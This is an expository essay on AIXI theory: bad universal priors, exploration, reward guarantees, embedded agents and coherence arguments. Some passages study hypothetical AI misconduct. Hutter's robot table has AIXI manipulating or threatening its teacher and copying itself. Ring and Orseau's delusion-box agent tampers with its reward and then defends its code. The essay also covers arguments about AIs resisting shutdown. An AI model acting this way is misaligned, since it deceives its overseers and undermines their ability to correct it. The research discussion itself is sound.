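A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude from this difference, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Suppose a routine gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the alternative actually gives 1. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that any deviation from the routine leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and 0.1 to the truth. Over 100 steps, the agent expects a total reward of 50 from the routine and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 from deviating, so it keeps to the routine. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.5 it then receives, so Bayes' rule leaves the 0.9 unchanged, and the comparison favours the routine at every later step too. The agent therefore never tries the alternative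 and receives half the reward it could have.

A second agent with the two probabilities swapped would deviate at once and discover that it was right. The two agents agree on what is possible, so they meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. But if both watched the routine, they would keep disagreeing about whether to leave it, even though their predictions of its rewards would match from the first step.

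The threat works only because the punishment is permanent. If a failed deviation cost the agent a single step's reward and it could then return to the routine, it would try the alternative whenever it had more than nine steps left, because the small chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every step would outweigh the likely loss of 0.5 once. Leike and Hutter note a matching exception to their negative results. If the agent always sees the full state of its environment, can always get from any state to any other, and looks further and further ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one.

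### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turned this kind of belief into a general construction. They start with any universal prior and any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and add an extra environment to the prior. This environment behaves just as the original prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the environment never gives any reward again. While the agent follows the policy, nothing it sees can count as evidence against the extra environment.

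The new prior gives weight 1/2 to the threatening environment and ε/2 to the original prior, where ε is a chosen threshold. With ε = 0.01, the relative weights are about 0.99 and 0.01, and they stay there as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. On a scale where 1 is the most the agent could receive, the expected reward from deviating is then slightly less than 0.01 at best. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter named this the dogmatic prior, because the threat of "hell" makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is computable, so for every policy there is a universal machine that makes it AIXI's only optimal policy.

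With ε = 0.01, a program written for the original machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Switching to the dogmatic machine would therefore raise the bound on a predictor's errors by at most 7, but it can make AIXI do nothing for the rest of its life.

Even prediction becomes unreliable when AIXI does it for reward. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right. AIXI will follow the policy and average 1/3 per bit, which is worse than tossing a coin. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the problem disappears, because no later punishment can deter it.

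These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would make AIXI dogmatic. Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural. But they also found that, without further assumptions about the machine, nobody can say that AIXI succeeds even at bandit problems, where an agent only has to find the best of several slot machines.

A milder failure can occur with any universal prior. Leike describes Laurent Orseau's "good enough effect", in which a Bayes-optimal agent in some environments eventually decides that more exploration is not worthwhile. If a better option opens up later, the agent misses it.

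Recent work has extended the dogmatic construction to agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. One of these, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all. Its designers had conjectured that its beliefs about untried actions would be sensible in all but exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproved this by choosing a universal machine that keeps such an agent from ever settling on the best response to its own beliefs. The problem may be worse for the agents the paper proposes, which model themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can believe that deviating would itself be evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards.

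### The indifference prior

With the indifference prior, AIXI has no reason to prefer any action to any other. Leike and Hutter assume a finite lifetime of *m* cycles and two possible actions, 0 and 1. They build a machine that treats the first *m* bits of every program as a key. The machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment where the key has a 1, and leaves the action unchanged where the key has a 0. The rest of the program runs as it would on an ordinary machine.

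All keys have the same length, so they have the same weight. Take an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1, with a lifetime of two cycles. The keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent chooses 0, two of the four keys leave the action unchanged and the agent gets 1, while the other two flip it and the agent gets nothing. If the agent chooses 1, the rewards are reversed. Either choice has an expected reward of 1/2. The first reward reveals the first bit of the key, but this doesn't help the agent in the second cycle, which depends on the second bit.

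The same argument works for every environment and every lifetime. Across all the keys, each sequence of actions reaches the environment equally often, whatever the agent does. All policies are therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule.

This machine is odder than the dogmatic one because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer and works only for the lifetime it was built for. A program for an ordinary machine needs *m* extra bits to run on it, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles.

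### The Gödel prior

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, relies on proofs that its programs never overestimate their own expected reward. Leike built a universal machine on which AIXItl finds no such proof, however high its limits on time, program length and proof length.

He assumed that AIXItl looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In cycle *k*, his machine first spends *k* steps searching for a contradiction in those axioms. If it finds one, it prints a rating of 2, although no policy can be worth more than 1. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

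A proof that some program never overrates itself on this machine would also prove that the search for a contradiction never succeeds, and so that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. AIXItl therefore approves no programs and has no action to take.

Unlike the other two constructions, this one leaves every probability unchanged, so AIXI would act the same on either machine. It changes only what AIXItl can prove. A system with stronger axioms could prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Leike's argument would apply to that system too, since the argument covers any system that cannot prove its own consistency. He considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and would rather put a time limit on a program that approximates AIXI's values directly, which requires no proofs.

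### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true on any universal machine, but Leike and Hutter found that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't provide a machine-independent reason to give AIXI special status.

To see why, consider any policy, however foolish, and another policy that supposedly beats it. There must be some history after which the two take different actions. An environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 at every later step if it takes any other. The second policy does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as the first in every environment. This environment is computable even if neither policy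 is, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Hutter's other main result does depend on the machine. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's average reward over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only if the score and the agent use the same machine. A dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's scale, and on some scales an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the claim that still holds, which is that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior.

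This weakens Hutter's claim that AIXI is uniquely defined. If the agent's lifetime is finite, a suitable choice of universal Turing machine could produce any policy, and Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer one choice to another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to that choice.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is to rule out contrived machines. Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt in 2010, but it failed. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short translator programs more likely than long ones, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each machine. A large share would have been a good reason to call a machine natural, but the process has no stable long-run shares.

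Hutter had suggested a simpler test: accept only machines that have a short translator on some reference machine. One could also require a short translator in the other direction. Together, these requirements would exclude the indifference machine for any long lifetime, but not a dogmatic machine for a simple policy. Such a machine takes little code to describe, and the translator in the other direction is 7 bits long. Someone would also still have to choose the reference machine.

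People could agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because it stands out, and lets everyone add interpreters for their favourite languages as data. This would give all users the same constants in their theorems, which is useful for prediction, but it would not show that an agent using the agreed machine acts well.

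Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the need to choose one. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proved that if a predictor spreads its initial belief over every universal machine, the resulting mixture is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine. The mixture needs weights, and choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. Meulemans and colleagues faced a similar problem for agents that act. Adopting a Solomonoff prior replaced an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

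### Data before action

Another reply is to show the agent plenty of data before it acts. If a recording showed someone leaving the routine and getting a reward of 1, it would refute the hypothesis that any deviation gives a reward of 0, and the agent in the example would then switch. A recording of the routine alone would not change the agent's behaviour, however long it was.

Data can thus correct for an unlucky choice of machine if the recording includes the right events, but it cannot protect against every machine. For any fixed recording, Leike and Hutter's theorem gives a dogmatic prior that fits it, as long as the chosen policy's expected future reward is still high enough. The policy only needs to repeat the recorded actions and then follow the routine, with the threat beginning when the recording ends.

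A predictor's initial data and its universal machine are also partly interchangeable. Young shows that conditioning his predictor on a set of sequences is equivalent to changing its universal machine, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the same point about data built into a machine's description. So initial data can be a sensible way to choose a prior, but whoever selects the data is then choosing the prior.

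### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration, and some agents that explore more escape the machine's influence in the long run. In the example, one forced deviation would double the agent's income, but if the threat were real, the agent would lose everything. The agent can find out whether the threat is real only by deviating, so no policy can do well in both cases. Meulemans and colleagues call safe exploration in the face of dogmatic beliefs a "critical open challenge".

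The agent's designers could reward it for exploring instead of forcing it to explore. It would be natural to base the bonus on the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, measured in bits. Trying the alternative would settle a question on which the agent's odds are 9 to 1, so the expected reduction is about 0.47 bits. The agent expects to lose 40 units of reward over 100 steps by deviating, so it will deviate only if the bonus is more than 85 units per bit. Over a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the bonus per bit would have to be ten times larger. The designers have to choose its size, and a bonus large enough to overcome a false dogma would also lead the agent into a real trap.

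Other bonuses may not lead to useful exploration at all. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off the display. Play keeps the display showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. A standard bonus for rarely seen observations favours play on any run of 64 steps or more, and a bonus for surprising observations favours it too. An agent following either bonus therefore forgoes inspection, which would have told it the only thing worth learning. The paper also shows that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, total undiscounted information gain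 ranks a more informative policy above a less informative one.

The agent could also leave risky experiments to a mentor. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor for occasional stretches of exploration. Over *T* steps, the number spent on this exploration grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. A mentor who knew that the alternative was safe could try it and correct the agent's dogma in one step, but a mentor who shared the dogma would also keep to the routine.

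## What can be said about how AIXI would behave without computing its actions?

Nobody can compute AIXI's next action, but it may still be possible to predict what its actions will achieve. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that no author can work out exactly what a character much cleverer than himself would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, developed the idea in *Belief in Intelligence*. He can predict the outcome of a game played by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, without predicting the moves, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and expects him to be strong enough to achieve it. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, he can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns.

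Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a reason why a strong chess program's moves have to be hard to predict. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by copying it. So as a program gets stronger, a spectator becomes more confident that it will win but less able to predict its next move.

### What the prediction needs

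The prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing his goal, competence and environment. If he is teaching a child, he may lose on purpose. If his opponent is as strong as he is, we can't predict from his strength that he will win. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against another perfect player.

The environment matters because it limits how a player can succeed. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Without that limit, "it will get what it wants" would leave open many possible endings to the game.

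We know exactly what AIXI's goal is, which is to maximise total reward, but its competence is harder to judge because a dogmatic prior can paralyse it. Its environment could be any computable one. Theorists therefore have to add assumptions about its prior, its environment or both to predict anything about AIXI.

### Guarantees about reward

Theorems about AIXI's performance resemble the prediction about Kasparov because they concern how much reward an agent gets, not how it gets it. Hutter proved one of the main ones in 2002, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) restates it. Suppose an agent takes over from another policy, with a record of everything that has happened so far. The agent is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the reward it can expect after taking over approaches the most that any agent could expect as the record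 grows. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is an AIXI whose prior covers that class.

One example is the set of slot machines with two levers, each of which pays out with a fixed probability. If the earlier policy pulled both levers thousands of times, the agent could choose the one that has paid more often. A self-optimising policy therefore exists, and AIXI must do about as well. If the earlier policy pulled only the left lever, the record contains no evidence about the right one. No policy is then self-optimising, and the theorem guarantees nothing about AIXI's performance. The same can happen when AIXI has to gather its own evidence, since it may never try the right lever.

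A guarantee about reward lets us predict AIXI's actions only where we can already work out the best ones. With the slot machine, the theorem almost settles what AIXI does, because the best action is clearly to pull the better lever. In chess against a fixed opponent, the theorem would guarantee results as good as possible in the long run, but nobody would know which moves produce them.

A stricter standard requires the agent to learn from its own experience. An agent's shortfall at any moment is how much less reward it can expect from then on than the best possible policy could. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall almost surely shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that every deterministic agent fails this test, including AIXI. If rewards are scaled so that the most an agent could receive is 1, AIXI's shortfall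 keeps returning to nearly 1/4 in some environments.

Agents that act partly at random can do better. An agent using Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that the average shortfall of such an agent shrinks to zero in any countable class of environments.

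This guarantee does not rule out disaster. The earlier agent gave probability 0.9 to the threat that leaving its routine would end all future reward. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs has a 10% chance of drawing the other hypothesis each time, so the chance that it is still following the routine after fifty draws is only about 0.5%. If the threat is real, the agent loses all future reward when it leaves the routine, but its shortfall is then zero because no policy could get any reward from that point on. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter generalised this worry in 2021. They showed that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

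### The same guarantee with different actions

Kim and Lee designed an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment and never plans ahead. It predicts the return of each possible action from the returns that followed its earlier actions. The return is the total reward over a fixed number of steps, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random.

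Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's shortfall almost surely ends up within any margin chosen in advance. If the margin is 0.1 and each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, then under their formulas the agent can act at random with a probability of at most 0.001 per step and must predict returns over at least 66 steps. The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach the margin. It also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right about its returns, which is demanding because future returns depend on what the agent itself will do.

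AIQI can still act quite differently from AIXI on the same evidence. In an example adapted from Kim and Lee's proof, each round consists of several actions. An agent earns 1 if it chooses action 1 every time, nothing if it starts with action 1 but later chooses something else, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. Suppose that an earlier policy often started with action 1 but then completed the sequence only 15% of the time. Starting with action 1 earned that policy 0.15 on average, so AIQI would start with something else when it took over. An agent that plans with a correct model of the task would realise that it doesn't have to repeat the earlier policy's mistakes, and would choose action 1 every time. AIQI is therefore not self-optimising, even though it does well when it learns from its own actions.

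### An AIXI robot in society

Some conclusions about AIXI's conduct come from asking what would bring it more reward. In his 2012 article, Hutter asked what would happen if someone let his imagined AIXI robot loose in society. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world, and without a teacher it would simply run out of battery. He then went through a list of questions:

| Question | Answer |
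|---|---|
| Would it learn from a teacher? | Yes |
| Would it take drugs, meaning tamper with its own reward? | Likely no, because it would die and so earn little in the long run |
| Would it make copies of itself or have descendants? | Likely yes, if it believed they were useful for its goals |
| Would it improve itself? | Likely yes, because this would increase its reward |
| Would it kill itself? | Likely yes if its upbringing led it to expect heaven, and likely no if it expected hell |
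| Would it manipulate its teacher? | It would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward |
| Would it be selfish, murderous or friendly? | Open |
| How would it treat another AIXI? | Open |

Only the answer about learning from a teacher rests on a mathematical result, from Hutter's 2005 book. Hutter calls four of the other answers "likely" and the whole subject essentially unexplored. He also thinks many of the answers depend on how the robot is brought up.

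Each of the "likely" answers combines AIXI's goal with an assumption about the world. The robot avoids drugs because drugs kill, and it copies itself if copies are useful. This reasoning is reasonable, but its conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions about the world. If the robot could tamper with its reward and stay alive, Hutter's reason for expecting it to refuse would no longer hold.

### The delusion box

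Mark Ring and Orseau examined that possibility in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace what it would otherwise observe, including its reward, with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different goals:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, as AIXI does. It programs the box to report the highest possible reward at every step.
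- The goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached some goal. It uses the box to produce that observation.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its observations correctly. It uses the box to make them easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It has little use for the box, which only shows it what it has programmed the box to show.

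If the reinforcement-learning agent's reward was meant to come from winning at chess, we could correctly predict that it would get a lot of reward but wrongly conclude that it would win many chess games. Kasparov's case is easier because he wants the win itself.

Ring and Orseau also allowed the environment to read and change the agent's code. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive with its code intact. Once the box gives it the highest reward, the agent can gain nothing more, but it can still lose the reward if something interferes with it. Hutter expected AIXI to refuse drugs because they would kill it, whereas this agent uses the box, which is comparable to a drug, and then protects itself.

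### Death and the scale of rewards

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, described death without adding anything to AIXI's definition. Some programs in AIXI's sum stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the chance that no observation arrives is 0.1. An agent that observes nothing can take no further action, so Martin and colleagues treat the missing 0.1 as the probability of death. They proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever.

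Suppose an agent has ten steps left and gets a reward of 0.5 at each step if it lives. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Living is then worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

Adding a constant to all the walker's utilities did not change whether she took her umbrella. It makes a difference here because death has no reward to shift, so its value stays at zero. The designers could avoid the problem by making death an explicit state and shifting its reward too. At −1 per step, ten steps of death would be worth −10, and the agent would again prefer to live.

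The general theorems concern an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If rewards are always negative and an action certain to kill it at once is available, the agent takes it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent might destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They accept that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

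AIXI doesn't know its environment, and Martin and colleagues show that the longer it survives, the safer it believes it is, even if the danger is constant. Suppose that every step carries a 1% risk of death. AIXI also considers a safe version of the same environment, with the same observations but no risk, and initially finds the two equally likely. Each time it survives, it considers the safe version slightly more likely. After 300 steps, it gives the risky version a probability of only about 5%, although the risk at the next step is still 1%. About one agent in twenty would live that long, but every one that did would reach the same conclusion. Only death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

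This doesn't make AIXI reckless in every case. Suppose the only danger is a cliff, and jumping off it is certain to kill AIXI. AIXI never jumps, so its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it did, and it continues to believe that a jump might kill it.

All of this depends on interpreting missing probability as death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, considers other ways to value histories that break off, including some that treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. Two agents with the same prior and rewards could then behave differently near the cliff because their designers chose different ways to value these histories, a case that AIXI's one-line definition seems to leave out.

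### Watching small approximations

Researchers can also run programs that resemble AIXI and see what they do. Joel Veness and colleagues published the best known of these, MC-AIXI-CTW, in 2011. One of its tasks was to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock if it has just won with it and otherwise chooses at random.

A player can exploit this by playing paper whenever the opponent is about to repeat rock. If the player otherwise chooses at random, it gains an average of 0.1 per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The average rises to 0.25 if it instead plays scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. Scissors wins, loses and draws equally often in those rounds, so its average score there is zero, but every loss is to rock and so leads to a certain win in the next round. AIXI's equation has no explicit rule for losing now in order to win later, but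 in a game this small we can deduce that AIXI would do it if it had learned the opponent's habit.

Kim and Lee report that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally in this game, in a simple form of poker with three cards, and in finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. Veness and colleagues watched it play a harder game, a version of Pacman in which it saw only part of the maze. They found that it learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, even though chasing them would have earned it more reward.

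Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI-CTW with a computable version of AIQI on the three smaller tasks, running each program eight times. AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time. MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 200 possible futures before each move in the two games and 40 on the grid, while AIQI made its predictions directly. Kim and Lee had reduced the number of simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable, so their results mainly show which program is faster. With far more computing time, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach the best possible score.

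In 2017, John Aslanides, Leike and Hutter published AIXIjs, a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser. Their agents searched small grids for a square that dispensed reward, and could see only their immediate surroundings. An approximation of AIXI generally did better than Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling has the stronger long-run guarantee. The Thompson sampler repeatedly picked one possible location for the square and walked there to check it, while the approximation of AIXI took all the possible locations into account when planning.

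Two of the three knowledge-seeking agents in AIXIjs got stuck in front of a source of random noise because they valued observations that were hard to predict. The third valued only observations that changed its beliefs, and it kept exploring. Another grid contained a square that altered the agent's sensors so that they reported an enormous reward from then on. The AIXI approximation used it, as Ring and Orseau's argument would suggest.

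These agents considered only a small set of environments that the researchers had chosen, so the experiments can't show what AIXI would do with an unlucky choice of universal machine.

### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI can predict that its rewards will stop, but it treats its own decision-making as outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the usual comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running his mind. Because AIXI's hypotheses are all programs and AIXI itself is not computable, none of them describes a world containing an exact copy of AIXI. If two AIXIs met, each would face an environment that its own prior left out, so the usual theorems about learning would not apply.

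Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with a longer list may choose different actions. It is then a different agent, and the new list may leave that agent out too. Theorists need a list that already includes the agents that use it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found one solution in 2015, using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. A program could ask the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering such questions at random. A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this agent has a randomized anytime algorithm, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable.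 They also note a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself. Hutter's robot would "likely" take such an opportunity.

Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct approach, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, rather than taking the agent's actions as given and predicting only how the environment responds. The agent's own actions then count as evidence about the world, so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted them, even though they may have little to do with how the environment works.

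This can prevent the agent from learning a simple rule. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same number as the reward. Ordinary AIXI gives this environment a fixed weight above zero and soon learns the rule. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI stays uncertain about the next reward, and the probability it gives to the rewards it has seen so far falls to zero. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance.

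Joint AIXI might still behave well in practice despite their negative result. The result relies on a sequence of actions that an imaginary adversary chooses and that no program could produce. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose those.

Meulemans and colleagues also let an agent treat its actions as evidence, and they see this as an advantage when it deals with agents like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that considers its opponent's choice independent of its own does better by defecting, whatever the opponent does. An agent that thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability *p* expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5 − 4*p* from defecting, so it cooperates if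 *p* is greater than 5/7. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself, for which *p* is 1.

This kind of similarity follows from a prior that favours short programs. A world with two copies of one agent takes less code to describe than a world with two unrelated agents, because the program can use the same code twice. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, including any other agents in it. They didn't prove that the link is strong enough to raise *p* above 5/7 whenever two similar agents meet, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

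If several AIQI agents interact and their hypotheses include one another, their policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain much by changing its policy alone. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents reach a different kind of equilibrium, where each agent's policy is best given its beliefs about how similar the others are to it, and two copies can cooperate. Hutter left open how one AIXI would treat another. The answer therefore depends partly on whether AIXI's definition lets it count its own choice as evidence about the other's.

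## Does saying that someone maximises expected utility rule out any behaviour?

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a simpler method that works for every agent, which is choosing a utility function to fit the behaviour. A robot might, for no reason, twitch left or right once a second for ten seconds, which allows 1,024 possible sequences of twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to the sequence the robot actually produces and 0 to the other 1,023, the robot maximises its utility. We could have done the same for any other sequence.

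Every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories, even if the environment is partly random. We can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which each action matches the agent's policy, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible value.

Shah was responding to the argument that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue a goal relentlessly, gather resources and resist being switched off. Some readers had drawn this conclusion from Yudkowsky's claim that such an AI would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, because we could not predict any inconsistent choices that would leave it worse off. The twitching robot is also an expected utility maximiser and does none of these things, so Shah concluded that the argument needs a further assumption about the AI's preferences.

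### Round trips

The usual evidence of inconsistency is a money pump, which is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one but that together leave her worse off. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the example of a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about where she is and how much money she has, but she may have wanted to make the round trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that an airline hasn't exploited a customer by selling her a flight to Paris and another one home.

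Ngo argues that saying someone maximises expected utility rules out some behaviour if utility attaches to states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, but none if it attaches to whole histories. If it attaches to states, the traveller's choices must all fit one fixed set of values, and paying to end up where she started does not fit unless she puts no value on money. Any series of choices is consistent if utility attaches to histories, because she may prefer the history in which she makes them.

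Requiring utility to be defined over states of the world would exclude some ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one time, even at the end of the thousand years, might not contain enough information to determine whether she succeeded. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

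States also rule out less than they seem to. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip. If these details count, she has not returned to the same state, and her choices are consistent after all. To call them inconsistent, we have to decide which details matter. Ngo therefore proposed giving up formal coherence as a way to predict real behaviour, and talking instead about how goal-directed an agent seems, which is openly a matter of judgement. (He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but stood by the broad thrust of the argument.)

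### Preferences behind the behaviour

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be consistent with maximising expected utility. She argues that a theory that rules nothing out can still tell us a lot about behaviour if it makes some kinds more likely than others.

She also argues that whether an agent is consistent depends on what is going on inside it. For example, two parked cars might each have a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other drive. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

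An AI assistant might buy someone a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could say that the assistant likes exactly this series of deals. But if it wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently in each comparison, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects such changes to produce a less wasteful version of the same assistant rather than one devoted to a particular series of deals. She does not know how strong the pressure to change is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

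In the discussion of Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody has explained what these internal preferences are, except by pointing back to behaviour. He compared utility to the health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about them, but they would not help a doctor design an artificial liver. Shah agreed with Grace that an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. He questioned the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all.

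Yudkowsky has since argued that training supplies this step. If developers grade an AI on the results it achieves, one that runs in circles will get poor grades, and training will remove that behaviour. This is plausible for systems trained in this way, but it depends on how people build AI and does not follow from the mathematics of expected utility.

### Does inconsistency always cost something?

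In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned whether the mathematics supports even the claim about wasteful choices. Writers on AI safety had often said that, according to certain "coherence theorems", an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own lights than another it could have chosen. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this:

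- The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms about preferences with utility functions. They contain nothing about losses.
- Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. They restrict beliefs but not preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

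Thornley's main doubt is about completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still can't choose, she is not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

A gap like this can lose her money. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she is a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests a rule that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the egg alone, because she has already given up the egg with the dollar. He argues that if she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, the rule never requires her to act against her preferences.

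Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending money-pump arguments, replied that an option she can no longer have gives her no reason to refuse the egg. Thornley answered that this might matter for what is rational, but he was only claiming that a capable AI might follow the rule. He also accepted that, after turning down a wide enough range of options, such an agent could eventually act as if it had no gaps, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

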